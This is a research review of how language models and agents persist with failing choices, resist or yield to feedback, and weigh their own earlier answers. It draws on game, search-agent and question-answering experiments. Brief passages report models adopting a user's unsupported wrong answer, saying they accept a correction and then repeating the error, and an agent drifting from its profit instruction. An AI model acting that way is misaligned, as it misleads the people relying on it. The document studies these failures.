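Barkett and colleagues conclude that escalation in language models depends on social and organisational context instead of being a fixed trait. The study with the character shows that a prompt can get o4-mini to favour a failing division, which is relevant to companies that write elaborate roles for their agents. But the broader conclusion relies on comparing studies that differed in the amount of money, the number of decisions, the wording and what counted as escalation, any of which could have changed the result.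 The argument about social context also depends mostly on the study of paired models, which has the reporting problems described above.

The researchers acknowledge that they used only one model and that the character's situation was extreme. Their most useful result is that o4-mini did not escalate in a standard investment case. This is weak evidence about other models, and weaker still about an agent whose user tells it the design is wrong after it has written half a program.

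### The fishing-net game

An agent builds up its own past step by step, while a model given an investment case reads about the past and answers once or twice. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that is closer to the agent's situation. It adapts a game that Eleanor Holton and colleagues designed to study why people stay with a goal for too long.

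The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. Each net holds only one kind of animal, and a full net earns a point. On every turn the player sees how many of each animal are on offer and accepts one of the offers. Choosing the same animal again adds to the net, while choosing a different one empties the net and starts it over with the new offer. The offers drift over time and sometimes jump, so a good choice can suddenly become a poor one.

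Suppose a net holds 20 animals and already contains 12 crabs. The player is now offered 2 crabs or 10 octopuses per turn. If the offers stay the same, filling the net with crabs will take four more turns, while switching to octopuses will take two, so the player should give up the 12 crabs. If the net already contained 18 crabs, one more turn would fill it, so the player should stay with crabs.

To measure persistence, the researchers used a tree search, a program that looks ahead through possible sequences of choices, to calculate how much a player would gain by abandoning the current net. The indifference point is the gain at which a player is equally likely to stay or switch. An optimal player has an indifference point of 0. A positive number means switching has to be clearly better before the player does it, and a negative number means the player switches too early. Because the calculation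 accounts for how full the net is, finishing a nearly full net doesn't count as excess persistence when it is the sensible choice.

Each model played 40 times. Centaur is a model that its developers trained on data from psychology experiments.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
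| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too high to calculate | Not reported | Not reported |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the same animal throughout 30 of its 40 games and switched only once in each of the other ten. The researchers shuffled the list on every turn, so the model was not simply picking the first item. GPT-5 switched, but it needed a larger advantage than people did.

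People also persisted too long, so a model can resemble humans here and still play badly. GPT-5's persistence hurt it only modestly, and it filled about 5% fewer nets than the human average. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people but filled fewer nets than GPT-5, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched. The number of completed nets alone wouldn't show this lack of skill. Centaur did far worse because it switched too readily, though it also often failed to name a valid option.

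The game resembles agent work in that the model picks its own goal, its earlier choices remain in its context, switching destroys real progress, and new evidence arrives during the task. Unlike Staw's case, the game also has a known right answer at every turn. But no user ever warns the model that its current net is a mistake. Evidence of a mistake comes only from the offers, so the game tests how the model responds to environment feedback rather than to correction.

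The game also doesn't show why a model persists, because every player had filled the net themselves. An experimenter could add a group that inherits a half-full net of crabs and test whether those players abandon it sooner.

Simple repetition is another possible explanation, and the main experiment in the same paper gives it some support. The experiment is a game in which the player picks one of six potions to brew and then guesses the order of the ingredients. Although there is no penalty for switching potions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, while getting the recipe right on only 7% of turns. People repeated a potion 54% of the time and were right on 40% of turns.

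No potion had more than 24 possible recipes, and the prompt listed all previous attempts, so a player could have found any recipe by trying the possibilities in order. Claude had no accumulated progress to protect, so a sunk cost can't explain its repetition. The earlier turns in its context may have made the same choice more likely. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the game's structure, Claude's success rate rose to 45%, so at least part of the problem came from the wording.

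A newer model, GPT-5.4, also played the potion game through a web page, as people had done. It tended to repeat the same potions and ingredients whether or not they worked, and was right on 27% of turns. Each failed attempt produced an empty flask, so the feedback was very clear. This looks more like feedback resistance than anything o4-mini did in the investment case, although again the feedback did not come from a person.

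### When the model has already read the experiment

Staw's study appears in textbooks and thousands of papers, so a language model trained on huge collections of text may recognise the case and have learned what result researchers expect. The prompts in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* kept Staw's two divisions, his sums of $10 million and $20 million, and even his dates of 1967 and 1972.

Recognizing the experiment could push a model's result in either direction. The model might imitate the participants described in its training data and put more money into the failing division, or it might give the textbook answer because escalation is considered an error. Recognition could therefore explain why o4-mini did not escalate. Molinaro and colleagues raise a similar concern about the fishing-net game, because the human data were public. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have played like a person partly because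 its training data included how people played.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), a preprint first posted in August 2026, proposes a way to separate these possibilities. Each experiment runs in four versions. The task is either the textbook version or a new one with the same structure and invented content, and the prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine job. Bose also varies the model's personality with a one-sentence instruction.

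The method works well on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer before the participant speaks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials. In some of those trials it stated the right answer before giving the wrong one, so it was apparently playing the part of an Asch participant.

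When the prompt named the experiment and included an instruction to be agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials on the textbook task but only 3.8% on the invented one, which replaced the lines on the card with strings of made-up symbols. Someone who had run only the textbook version would have reported a strong human-like effect.

Researchers could apply the method to Staw's design by replacing the two divisions with, say, two invented research stations and comparing the results. If o4-mini escalated with the research stations but not with consumer and industrial products, it probably avoided escalation in the original case because it recognised the experiment. If it escalated only when the prompt mentioned escalation of commitment, it would be reproducing the behaviour the prompt had named. The prompt for the vice president's character mentioned sunk costs, which comes close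 to naming the effect being tested in that study.

Bose ran the four versions for sunk costs, but only on gpt-oss-120B. In each, money already spent changed the share of decisions to continue by less than two percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. This makes it less likely that the model was just repeating a textbook answer. But the cases stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. Such a strong hint could have kept a weak tendency to continue from affecting the model's choice.

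*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on the story of the airline and its plane, once in Arkes and Blumer's words and once in an edited version. In all 2,000 responses, Jev decided not to invest, so a count of decisions would have shown no effect from money already spent. Yet the average probability Jev assigned to investing rose when money had already been spent, from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original story and from zero to about 9% in the edited one.

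The increase was at least as large in the edited story, so memory of the exact text probably didn't cause it. As with people, some of the increase could be reasonable, because the story doesn't hold future costs and benefits fixed. Even if all of it were bias, it would change a decision only when the options were already close.

Even with new names and wording, a model could still recognise the general plan of an escalation experiment. Bose suggests adding false labels, for example by telling a model that a conformity task is a study of something else, to see whether it follows the label or the task. Experimenters can also drop the business story and give an agent ordinary work with a history they control. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) does this with search agents and documents about fictional entities.

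## Whether failed work keeps an agent on the same path

After ten searches in the wrong place, an agent has good reason to look elsewhere, but those searches are still in its context when it chooses the next one. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026), Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu measured how a record of failed work affects whether an agent changes direction. It made most of their agents slightly less likely to do so, and one far less likely. Telling the agents that the work was their own made no detectable difference.

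### The search task

A program wrote 200 small fictional worlds for the experiment, each with a question and a few dozen documents at most. In one world, the question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. An agent can find the answer from four documents. It can learn from them that the curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation, that Dagny Hollman led the delegation and was the curator, that she left in 1951 to start an organisation in Harrowgate, and that this organisation was Cobalt Laboratories. Other documents lead from the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to Meridian Analytics, but never connect to the answer.

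The agent can search by keyword, which returns up to three titles with short excerpts, or open a document. It has 12 calls in total and then must answer.

Before each run, the researchers put 0, 2, 5 or 10 fabricated steps into the agent's history, in the same format as its own tool calls. These steps were searches along the dead-end route, with the results the search tool would have returned. The user then told the agent to continue where it had left off and answer the question.

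The researchers counted a strategy switch if at least one new search returned mostly documents from the productive route. The agent didn't have to open those documents or answer correctly, and the paper reports no accuracy for this experiment. An agent that answered without searching again counted as not switching, so a low switch rate can mean that agents kept searching in the wrong place or that they stopped searching too early.

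### Separating failed work from a long context

Ten extra steps also make the context longer, which can harm a model's performance whatever the steps contain. Xiao and Yu therefore built a neutral history of ten fabricated searches, with the same number of results and a total length within 5% of the dead-end history. Its documents had nothing to do with either route. The comparison splits the total loss of switching into two parts:

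p0 − pD = (p0 − pN) + (pN − pD)

Here p0 is the share of runs in which the agent switches when it starts with no history, pN is the share after the neutral history, and pD is the share after ten dead-end steps. The first bracket is the drop in switching from having any history of that length. The second is the further drop from the dead-end content.

Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% after the neutral history and 23.5% after the dead-end history. Context length accounts for 13.0 points of this 76.5-point drop, and dead-end content accounts for the other 63.5. The other models switched in every run after a neutral history, so their entire drop came from the dead-end content.

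| Model | Switched after dead-end history | Loss from dead-end content (points) | Switching after another's work minus after its own (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 23.5% | 63.5 | −8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 82.6% | 17.4 | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.0% | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.0% | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.5% | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.3% | 6.7 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 5.0 | 0.0 |
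| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4% | 3.6 | +2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The loss from dead-end content was statistically detectable in every model except MiniMax M2.5, even after a correction for testing several models. But apart from Qwen3-Next, an outlier, the models still found the productive route in more than four runs out of five after ten steps in the wrong direction.

Qwen3-Next was already much less likely to switch paths after just two dead-end steps. If the amount of work already done were the main influence, two steps should matter much less than ten.

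The two histories also differ in ways other than failure. The dead-end steps look relevant to the question, and an agent might mistake Meridian Analytics for the answer. The search tool returned ordinary documents along this route, so the agent had to work out that it led nowhere. The user also asked the agent to continue from where it left off. After a dead-end history, an obedient agent could read that request as an instruction to stay on the same route, while a neutral history has no route to stay on. Some of the 63.5 points may therefore reflect obedience. Repeating the experiment with a message that only asked for the answer would show how much.

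### Whose work it was

An agent that persists out of self-justification should abandon another agent's failed work more readily than its own. To test this, Xiao and Yu summarized the steps in a short text and placed it before the question. One version described the steps as the agent's own work so far, and the other as notes from a previous assistant.

If agents defend their own work, they should switch more often after someone else's work, and the last column of the table should be positive. No model showed a detectable difference. The largest estimate was in the opposite direction, as was o4-mini's response to responsibility in Staw's investment case. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often after someone else's work (95% interval −15.6 to −0.3), but this may be chance, since p = 0.056 before any correction.

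This result is a difficulty for the analogy with people, but the test was weaker than it looks. For Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was exactly zero, with an interval of ±1.9 points. The paper reports the same interval where both groups switched in every run, so these three models probably switched every time, whoever had supposedly done the work. If so, the summary wasn't keeping them on the same path, and there was no such effect for ownership to strengthen. Qwen3-Next is a better test because its switching varied.

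Telling a model that it did the earlier work may also be a poor way to make it treat the work as its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that telling a model who wrote the code barely changed its rating, but that it rated code more favourably when the code came from its own earlier turn. A stronger test of ownership would compare an agent that had made the tool calls itself with one given a log of the same calls by another agent.

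### Agents that did the failed work themselves

Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version with no fabricated history. They rigged the search tool so that the agent's first five searches favoured the dead-end documents. Later searches worked normally, within the same limit of 12 calls.

Many runs ended before the model reached a normal search. Qwen3-Next reached one in 25 of 200 runs, but switched in 24 of them. Opus 5 reached one in 199 runs and switched in 85% of them, the same rate as after ten fabricated steps. Haiku 4.5 reached one in 76 of 196 runs and switched in 49% of them, compared with 93% after the fabricated history.

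Haiku's result might suggest that work an agent has really done is harder to abandon, but this version cannot isolate the effect of failed work. Agents that did the work themselves had at most seven calls left when the search tool began to work normally, while agents with a fabricated history still had all 12. The runs that got this far were also a selected group, since an agent that believed the dead-end answer could stop earlier. No agents did five neutral searches of their own for comparison.

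### Imitation as an explanation

A language model learns to predict how a text continues. After ten searches about an organising committee, another such search is a likely continuation, and the agent could run it even if it had no past decision to defend. Xiao and Yu did not test this explanation, so it is only an inference about their agents. Other experiments show that models copy their own histories, including the mistakes.

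The most direct evidence comes from very small models. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan measured the probability a model gave to a failing action within a fixed set of four. This probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the failed call and its error message were in the context. Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that did not indicate success or failure, and found that the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect, measured in log-probability. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

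*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found similar copying in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote short programs. Putting ten earlier attempts in the context raised the share of new programs that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. The model repeated its worst attempt 3.1% of the time, up from 0.7%, and its best attempt 1.8% of the time, up from 1.1%. When each attempt was shown with its true score, it repeated the worst 2.5% of the time and the best 3.0%. The scores helped, but much less than one would want from an agent that is supposed to learn from failure.

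Copying can also spread errors through a long task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total, then inserted wrong totals into the models' earlier answers. With the length of the history held fixed, models made more mistakes at turn 100 when more of their earlier answers were wrong. Larger models were no less vulnerable. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Xiao and Yu used the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next, which lacks this separate reasoning phase. That might help explain why it did so much worse than the other models they tested. Running the reasoning version would be an easy way to check.

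Agents can continue a pattern that another model started. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini managed a simulated stock portfolio for 30 steps and drifted away from its instruction to maximise profit. Newer models resisted the same pressure when they began from scratch, but Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift when they took over GPT-4o-mini's history. Versions that reasoned before acting generally resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the stock-trading tests. The newer models had not made the earlier choices, so they probably did not continue the drift out of a need to justify them.

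If copying is part of the problem, a shorter history should help. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that it can. Across eight tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its full history, 64.9 with only the six most recent rounds, and 68.9 when the software periodically cleared older rounds. The model also gave more attention to its own earlier replies as the history grew. This attention pattern is only correlational evidence, and a shorter context may help for other reasons.

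Imitation would also explain why Bose found almost no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, since a sentence about money already spent contains no actions for a model to repeat.

But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the neutral history was also a run of similar searches, and eight of the nine models always switched away from it. The dead-end steps probably had more influence because they looked like progress towards an answer. Researchers could separate the two causes by adding a document that rules out Meridian Analytics. This should restore switching if the agents had mistaken Meridian Analytics for the answer, but help much less if they were copying the searches.

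### Misleading search results and a user's wrong guess

Xiao and Yu's other experiments show that an agent can resist one misleading influence but not another. In one, the agent had three calls, and the first page of search results contained a document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was neutral. Moving the document supporting the wrong answer to the top made nine of the ten models detectably more likely to give that answer, by 7.6 to 66 points. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a reliable estimate.

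When models were given all the evidence as full text instead of having to search for it, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable order effect, of 7.5 points. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the need to search may not fully explain the difference. When models had to search, MiniMax M2.5 had the largest order effect, at 66 points, although dead-end work had not affected it at all. It is therefore hard to describe any of these models as generally stubborn or open-minded.

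In the experiment on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, the agent had eight calls to find the author of a fictional work. Three documents supported the right author and three the wrong one, but the records from the time pointed to the right one. In some runs, the user suggested the wrong author, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check.

This tentative guess lowered accuracy by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no detectable effect on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The models that did worse went wrong at different stages. Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its searches, compared with 14% when the user made no suggestion. The search tool matched keywords, so Luna found a document with evidence against the user's guess in only 20.5% of runs, down from 76%. Qwen3-Next usually found such documents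 but opened them less often. MiniMax M2.5 opened such a document in 135 runs and still gave the user's answer in 45% of those runs.

The researchers then added an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis. The table compares runs with and without this instruction, all of which included the user's wrong guess.

| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong guess (points) | Change in opening counter-evidence (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
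|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +1.5 | +30.1 |

When instructed to open at least one source for each candidate, MiniMax M2.5 opened more counter-evidence, but its accuracy fell by 12.5 points. GLM-5 became much more accurate with the same instruction, though it opened hardly any more counter-evidence. It had usually opened that evidence already, so the instruction may have changed how it weighed the documents.

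Similar instructions work better in a task with simpler feedback. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models discover a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers and learning whether each set fitted the rule. Instructions to consider counterexamples raised average success from 42% to 56% among models that reasoned before answering. In this game, a result that contradicts the model's guess proves the guess wrong, whereas a search agent that finds two conflicting documents still has to decide which one to believe.

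In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a correct guess from the user raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points. Asking agents to state their own hypothesis before searching had little effect on most of them, but they had no basis for guessing the author of an invented book. Trust in the user explains these results at least as well as attachment to a hypothesis does. An agent that gives a user's tentative guess this much weight might readily accept a correction, even a wrong one.

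### How far the results apply to longer tasks

The documents had a median length of 17 or 18 words, and each world had at most 29 of them. An agent could abandon ten failed searches and lose almost nothing, whereas a coding agent that changes its design may have to rewrite files that other parts of the program already use.

Fable 5's safety layer blocked the fabricated histories, so the main test of failed work excluded it. Other models may have noticed that something was wrong with the histories. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes recognise inserted turns as foreign, or depart from them without saying so, and that some are less likely to claim unsuccessful work as their own. A model that doubts it did the work has less reason to defend it, so the test could miss a real effect of ownership.

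No user in these experiments tells the agent that it is on the wrong path. In the main test of failed work, the user sends only one message after the dead-end steps, asking the agent to carry on.

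## Why models keep an answer after being told it is wrong

In question-answering tests, unlike in the search experiments, a model can try again after it is told that its answer is wrong. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models targeted feedback for up to ten rounds per question, and the models still repeated many of their errors. In other experiments, models gave up correct answers because of unsupported objections, and the same model can make both kinds of error.

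### Ten rounds of feedback

In *Feedback Friction*, a model called the solver answered a question. If the answer was wrong, the solver received feedback and tried again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in its context. This continued until the solver was right or had used ten rounds.

The feedback came in three grades. The simplest only told the solver that its answer was wrong. For the second grade, the solver was shown the correct answer and wrote advice, which it then had to use without the answer in view. For the best grade, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote the advice with access to the correct answer and, for five of the nine tasks, a worked solution. A filter masked the correct answer wherever it appeared in the advice, so the solver could not copy it.

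The nine tasks were two sets of competition mathematics problems, two trivia quizzes, two broad exams, a difficult science test (GPQA), and two sets of five-digit multiplications, one in base 16. The solvers were three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models came out between December 2024 and April 2025, so the results are for models now well over a year old.

Better feedback raised scores substantially. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% with the best feedback, 26.7 percentage points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Scores typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Even the best models finished 15% to 25% below their target accuracy on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA.

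Jiang and colleagues define target accuracy as the score a solver would get if it made full use of the feedback it received. They give no formula, but they note that poor feedback lowers the target. This suggests adding the questions the solver got right to the unsolved ones that had good feedback. If a solver got 80 of 100 questions right, and 14 of the other 20 had clear and accurate feedback, its target would be 94%.

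OpenAI's o4-mini therefore classified the two Claude models' remaining errors by the reason they persisted. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators 96% of the time on a sample. The table gives the share of persistent errors that it attributed to feedback resistance.

| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad exam) | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
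| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

Most of the other errors came from faulty feedback. The highest percentages are based on very few questions, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the 85.7% on GPQA could be six errors out of seven.

It is also hard to tell a solver that ignores good advice from one that can't carry it out. No solver got more than 20% of the base-16 multiplications right, and it seems likelier that they couldn't do the arithmetic than that they resisted the feedback. Multiple-choice questions provide cleaner evidence, because a solver needs no knowledge of the subject to avoid an option it has already been told is wrong. Each GPQA question has four options, so a solver that never repeated an answer would be right by its fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options.

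Some of this persistence may have been justified. In the paper's main example of resistance, Llama 4 Scout had to name the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution. It chose wheat and cited the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The feedback pointed it towards a different cereal, but it chose wheat again. Histories of the Green Revolution usually start with the wheat that Borlaug bred in Mexico, so the answer key may have been wrong.

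### What could explain the resistance

Jiang and colleagues looked at several possible causes. Models were no more resistant to feedback on questions about well-known subjects than on questions about obscure ones. Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplications than on five-digit ones, so longer calculations were not the cause either. The three Llama models tended to fail on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them failed, all three failed only two. Presenting the feedback as a conversation instead of a single long prompt made little difference.

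The researchers then tried to force the solvers to change their answers. Making the output more random in each round barely helped. It worked better to have the solver write 25 answers, discard any it had given in earlier rounds, and choose at random among the rest, but scores still fell short of the target. On a four-option question, this method can fail repeatedly only if all 25 new answers repeat earlier mistakes.

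Confidence was the only explanation that seemed to fit the results. The researchers estimated it by having solvers answer each question 50 times and measuring how much the answers varied. Feedback fixed almost none of the initial errors on questions where the answers hardly varied, but 40% to 80% where they varied a lot.

This test is partly circular, because the solver already had the feedback in its context when it wrote the 50 answers. If it gives the same wrong answer all 50 times, it has already failed to update on the feedback, regardless of how confident it was beforehand. The researchers also measured confidence before any feedback, using the probability of the solver's first answer, but this predicted improvement poorly.

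Solvers rarely objected to the feedback. When the researchers asked solvers whether they understood it, more than 95% of the replies were yes, and more than 96% expressed willingness to update. In one case, Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The answer is one half, but Llama answered one quarter. The feedback explained that it had drawn the boundary of the region wrongly. Llama wrote that its understanding had changed and described the correct boundary, but answered one quarter again.

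Saying yes to a correction is weak evidence that a model has accepted it. Yes is the usual response to advice and takes only one word, while a new solution requires the model to redo the geometry. The model here may have accepted the correction but failed to make a new plan from it.

### Feedback and newer models

A model that has to revise an answer may find the error without feedback, so *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revisions written with and without it.

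The synthetic data started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions. Another model inserted an error into each answer in four different ways, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial step. It also wrote a short, casual, user-style complaint explaining the fix. The natural data came from 1,000 real cases in which a user had complained about a model's answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had addressed the problem.

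| Data | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Synthetic | Qwen3-8B (small) | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Natural | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% |
| Natural | Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% |

The paper reports inconsistent figures for Qwen3-8B on the synthetic data. Its main text gives 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it, while its detailed results give the figures above.

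The gain from feedback looks small for Gemini 3 Flash because it had already fixed most of the errors by itself. It failed on about 274 of the 2,000 synthetic cases without feedback, and it fixed 205 of these, or about three-quarters, once it received feedback. On the natural data, it fixed 215 of about 300 failures with feedback. Qwen3-8B fixed 274 of about 740.

Newer models still fail to use some correct feedback, but a capable one fails much less often than the headline result from *Feedback Friction* might suggest. Gemini 3 Flash failed to fix 4.4% of the synthetic errors even though the user had explained how. The 11% failure rate on natural data is less certain because some real users only complained that something was wrong, and because the automatic ratings agreed poorly with a human check (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

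These figures don't measure how much models have improved since 2025, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave each model one attempt and told it the solution, whereas Jiang and colleagues gave many attempts and masked the answer. Vaguer feedback helped less. Telling Gemini 3 Flash only that its answer was wrong raised its rate on a smaller synthetic sample by just 3.4 points.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of measuring improvement, having a language model choose the better of two answers. They picked out cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose that revision in 54.6% of the synthetic cases and 34% of the natural ones. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more, and the judge seems to have favored those changes. A benchmark scored this way could miss many corrections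 that worked.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B revised text that another model had written, so they had no answer of their own to keep. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model responds when it can see its own earlier answer.

Most of the work used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. It answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options, rescaled to match how often it was right.

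The model then received a second prompt that repeated the question. In half of the conditions, this prompt also showed the model's first answer, and in the other half it replaced the answer with "xx". Psychologists can't hide a person's first answer in this way, because people remember what they said. The prompt also included another language model's answer to the same question and a stated accuracy for that model, from 50% to 100%. The other model's answer agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. The researchers made up this adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked. Finally, Gemma answered again, and the researchers measured how confident it now was in its first answer.

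Gemma showed choice-supportive bias, which means higher confidence in an answer because one has already given it. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its first answer 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. When the adviser's answer was blanked out, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, though this gave the model no new information about the city.

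Gemma also gave opposing advice far too much weight. By Bayes' rule, someone choosing between two options should switch only if their confidence in their own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this standard with what Gemma did when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below (Bayes' rule) | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
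|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma was told in the prompt that an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than chance. Yet when Gemma was 75% sure of its answer, it usually switched after this adviser disagreed. Across all adviser accuracies, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would. Supporting advice had close to the right effect, at 1.1 times the Bayesian amount.

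A rough calculation shows how the two biases combine. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

A Bayesian update would lower Gemma's confidence in its first answer by 17 points. When that answer is hidden, Gemma's confidence falls by about 43 points to 37%, and it switches answers. When the answer is visible, the correction lowers Gemma's confidence by 34 points, which is still twice the Bayesian amount. But seeing the answer adds 21 points, so Gemma ends up at 67% and keeps its answer.

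These numbers apply average effects to a single case, but they match the pattern in the data. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was on average 30 points too low when its answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. The second error is fairly small because two large errors mostly cancel. Removing old answers from the context might therefore make such a model less stubborn but much more likely to give in to wrong advice.

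The researchers tested simpler explanations for the choice-supportive bias. Gemma was not just copying its first answer. In a task that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. The bias also appeared with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so it was not due to the model favoring text in its context over facts learned in training.

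The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then switched answers about equally often whether the first answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Seeing another model's answer should affect Gemma more than seeing its own, because only the other model's answer adds some evidence about the question, but the effect was the reverse.

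The result also differs from that of the search experiment, where telling agents that the failed work was their own made no detectable difference. Ownership mattered only for the answer, perhaps because an answer commits a model to a claim and a list of failed searches does not. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. All the models in the study are now old, and testing current ones would be cheap.

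### Caving and stubbornness on the same questions

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on the same questions. It defines contextual stubbornness as keeping an answer when the context supports a different one. The benchmark has 300 test questions, and each model is scored only on those it answers correctly without help. In some versions of a question, the user endorses a wrong answer without giving evidence. Other versions include a passage that supports a different answer, and some include both the user's claim and the passage.

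The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from 2026, with and without three methods meant to change how it uses its context.

| Method | Adopted the user's unsupported answer | Failed to adopt the passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 49.5% |
| Filtering the prompt (S2A) | 9.3% | 68.7% |
| Strengthening the influence of context (CAD) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| SPAE | 6.0% | 39.8% |

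Filtering the prompt made the model less likely to give in to user pressure but more likely to resist correction. CAD made it less likely to resist correction but more likely to give in. SPAE, the method He and colleagues propose, reduced both errors. It first asks the model to quote the parts of the prompt that contain user pressure and those that contain relevant information. It then reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. When the researchers applied the same attention changes to randomly chosen words, the model did worse than with no method.

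The conflicting passages are false, so the second column doesn't measure how often the model ignores good corrections. The researchers made the passages by replacing the right answer in a real passage with a wrong one, or by writing a short note supporting a wrong option. The benchmark still treats the passage's answer as correct, so a model that sensibly keeps its right answer is counted as ignoring a correction.

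He et al. also presented the claim and the passage after the model had answered, which is closer to a correction. Qwen2.5-14B then adopted the passage's answer only 5.4 percentage points more often than the user's unsupported one, so it hardly distinguished between them. The gap was 37.4 points for the newer Qwen3.8-27B. A system prompt explaining the difference between information and unsupported claims widened that gap to 69.1 points.

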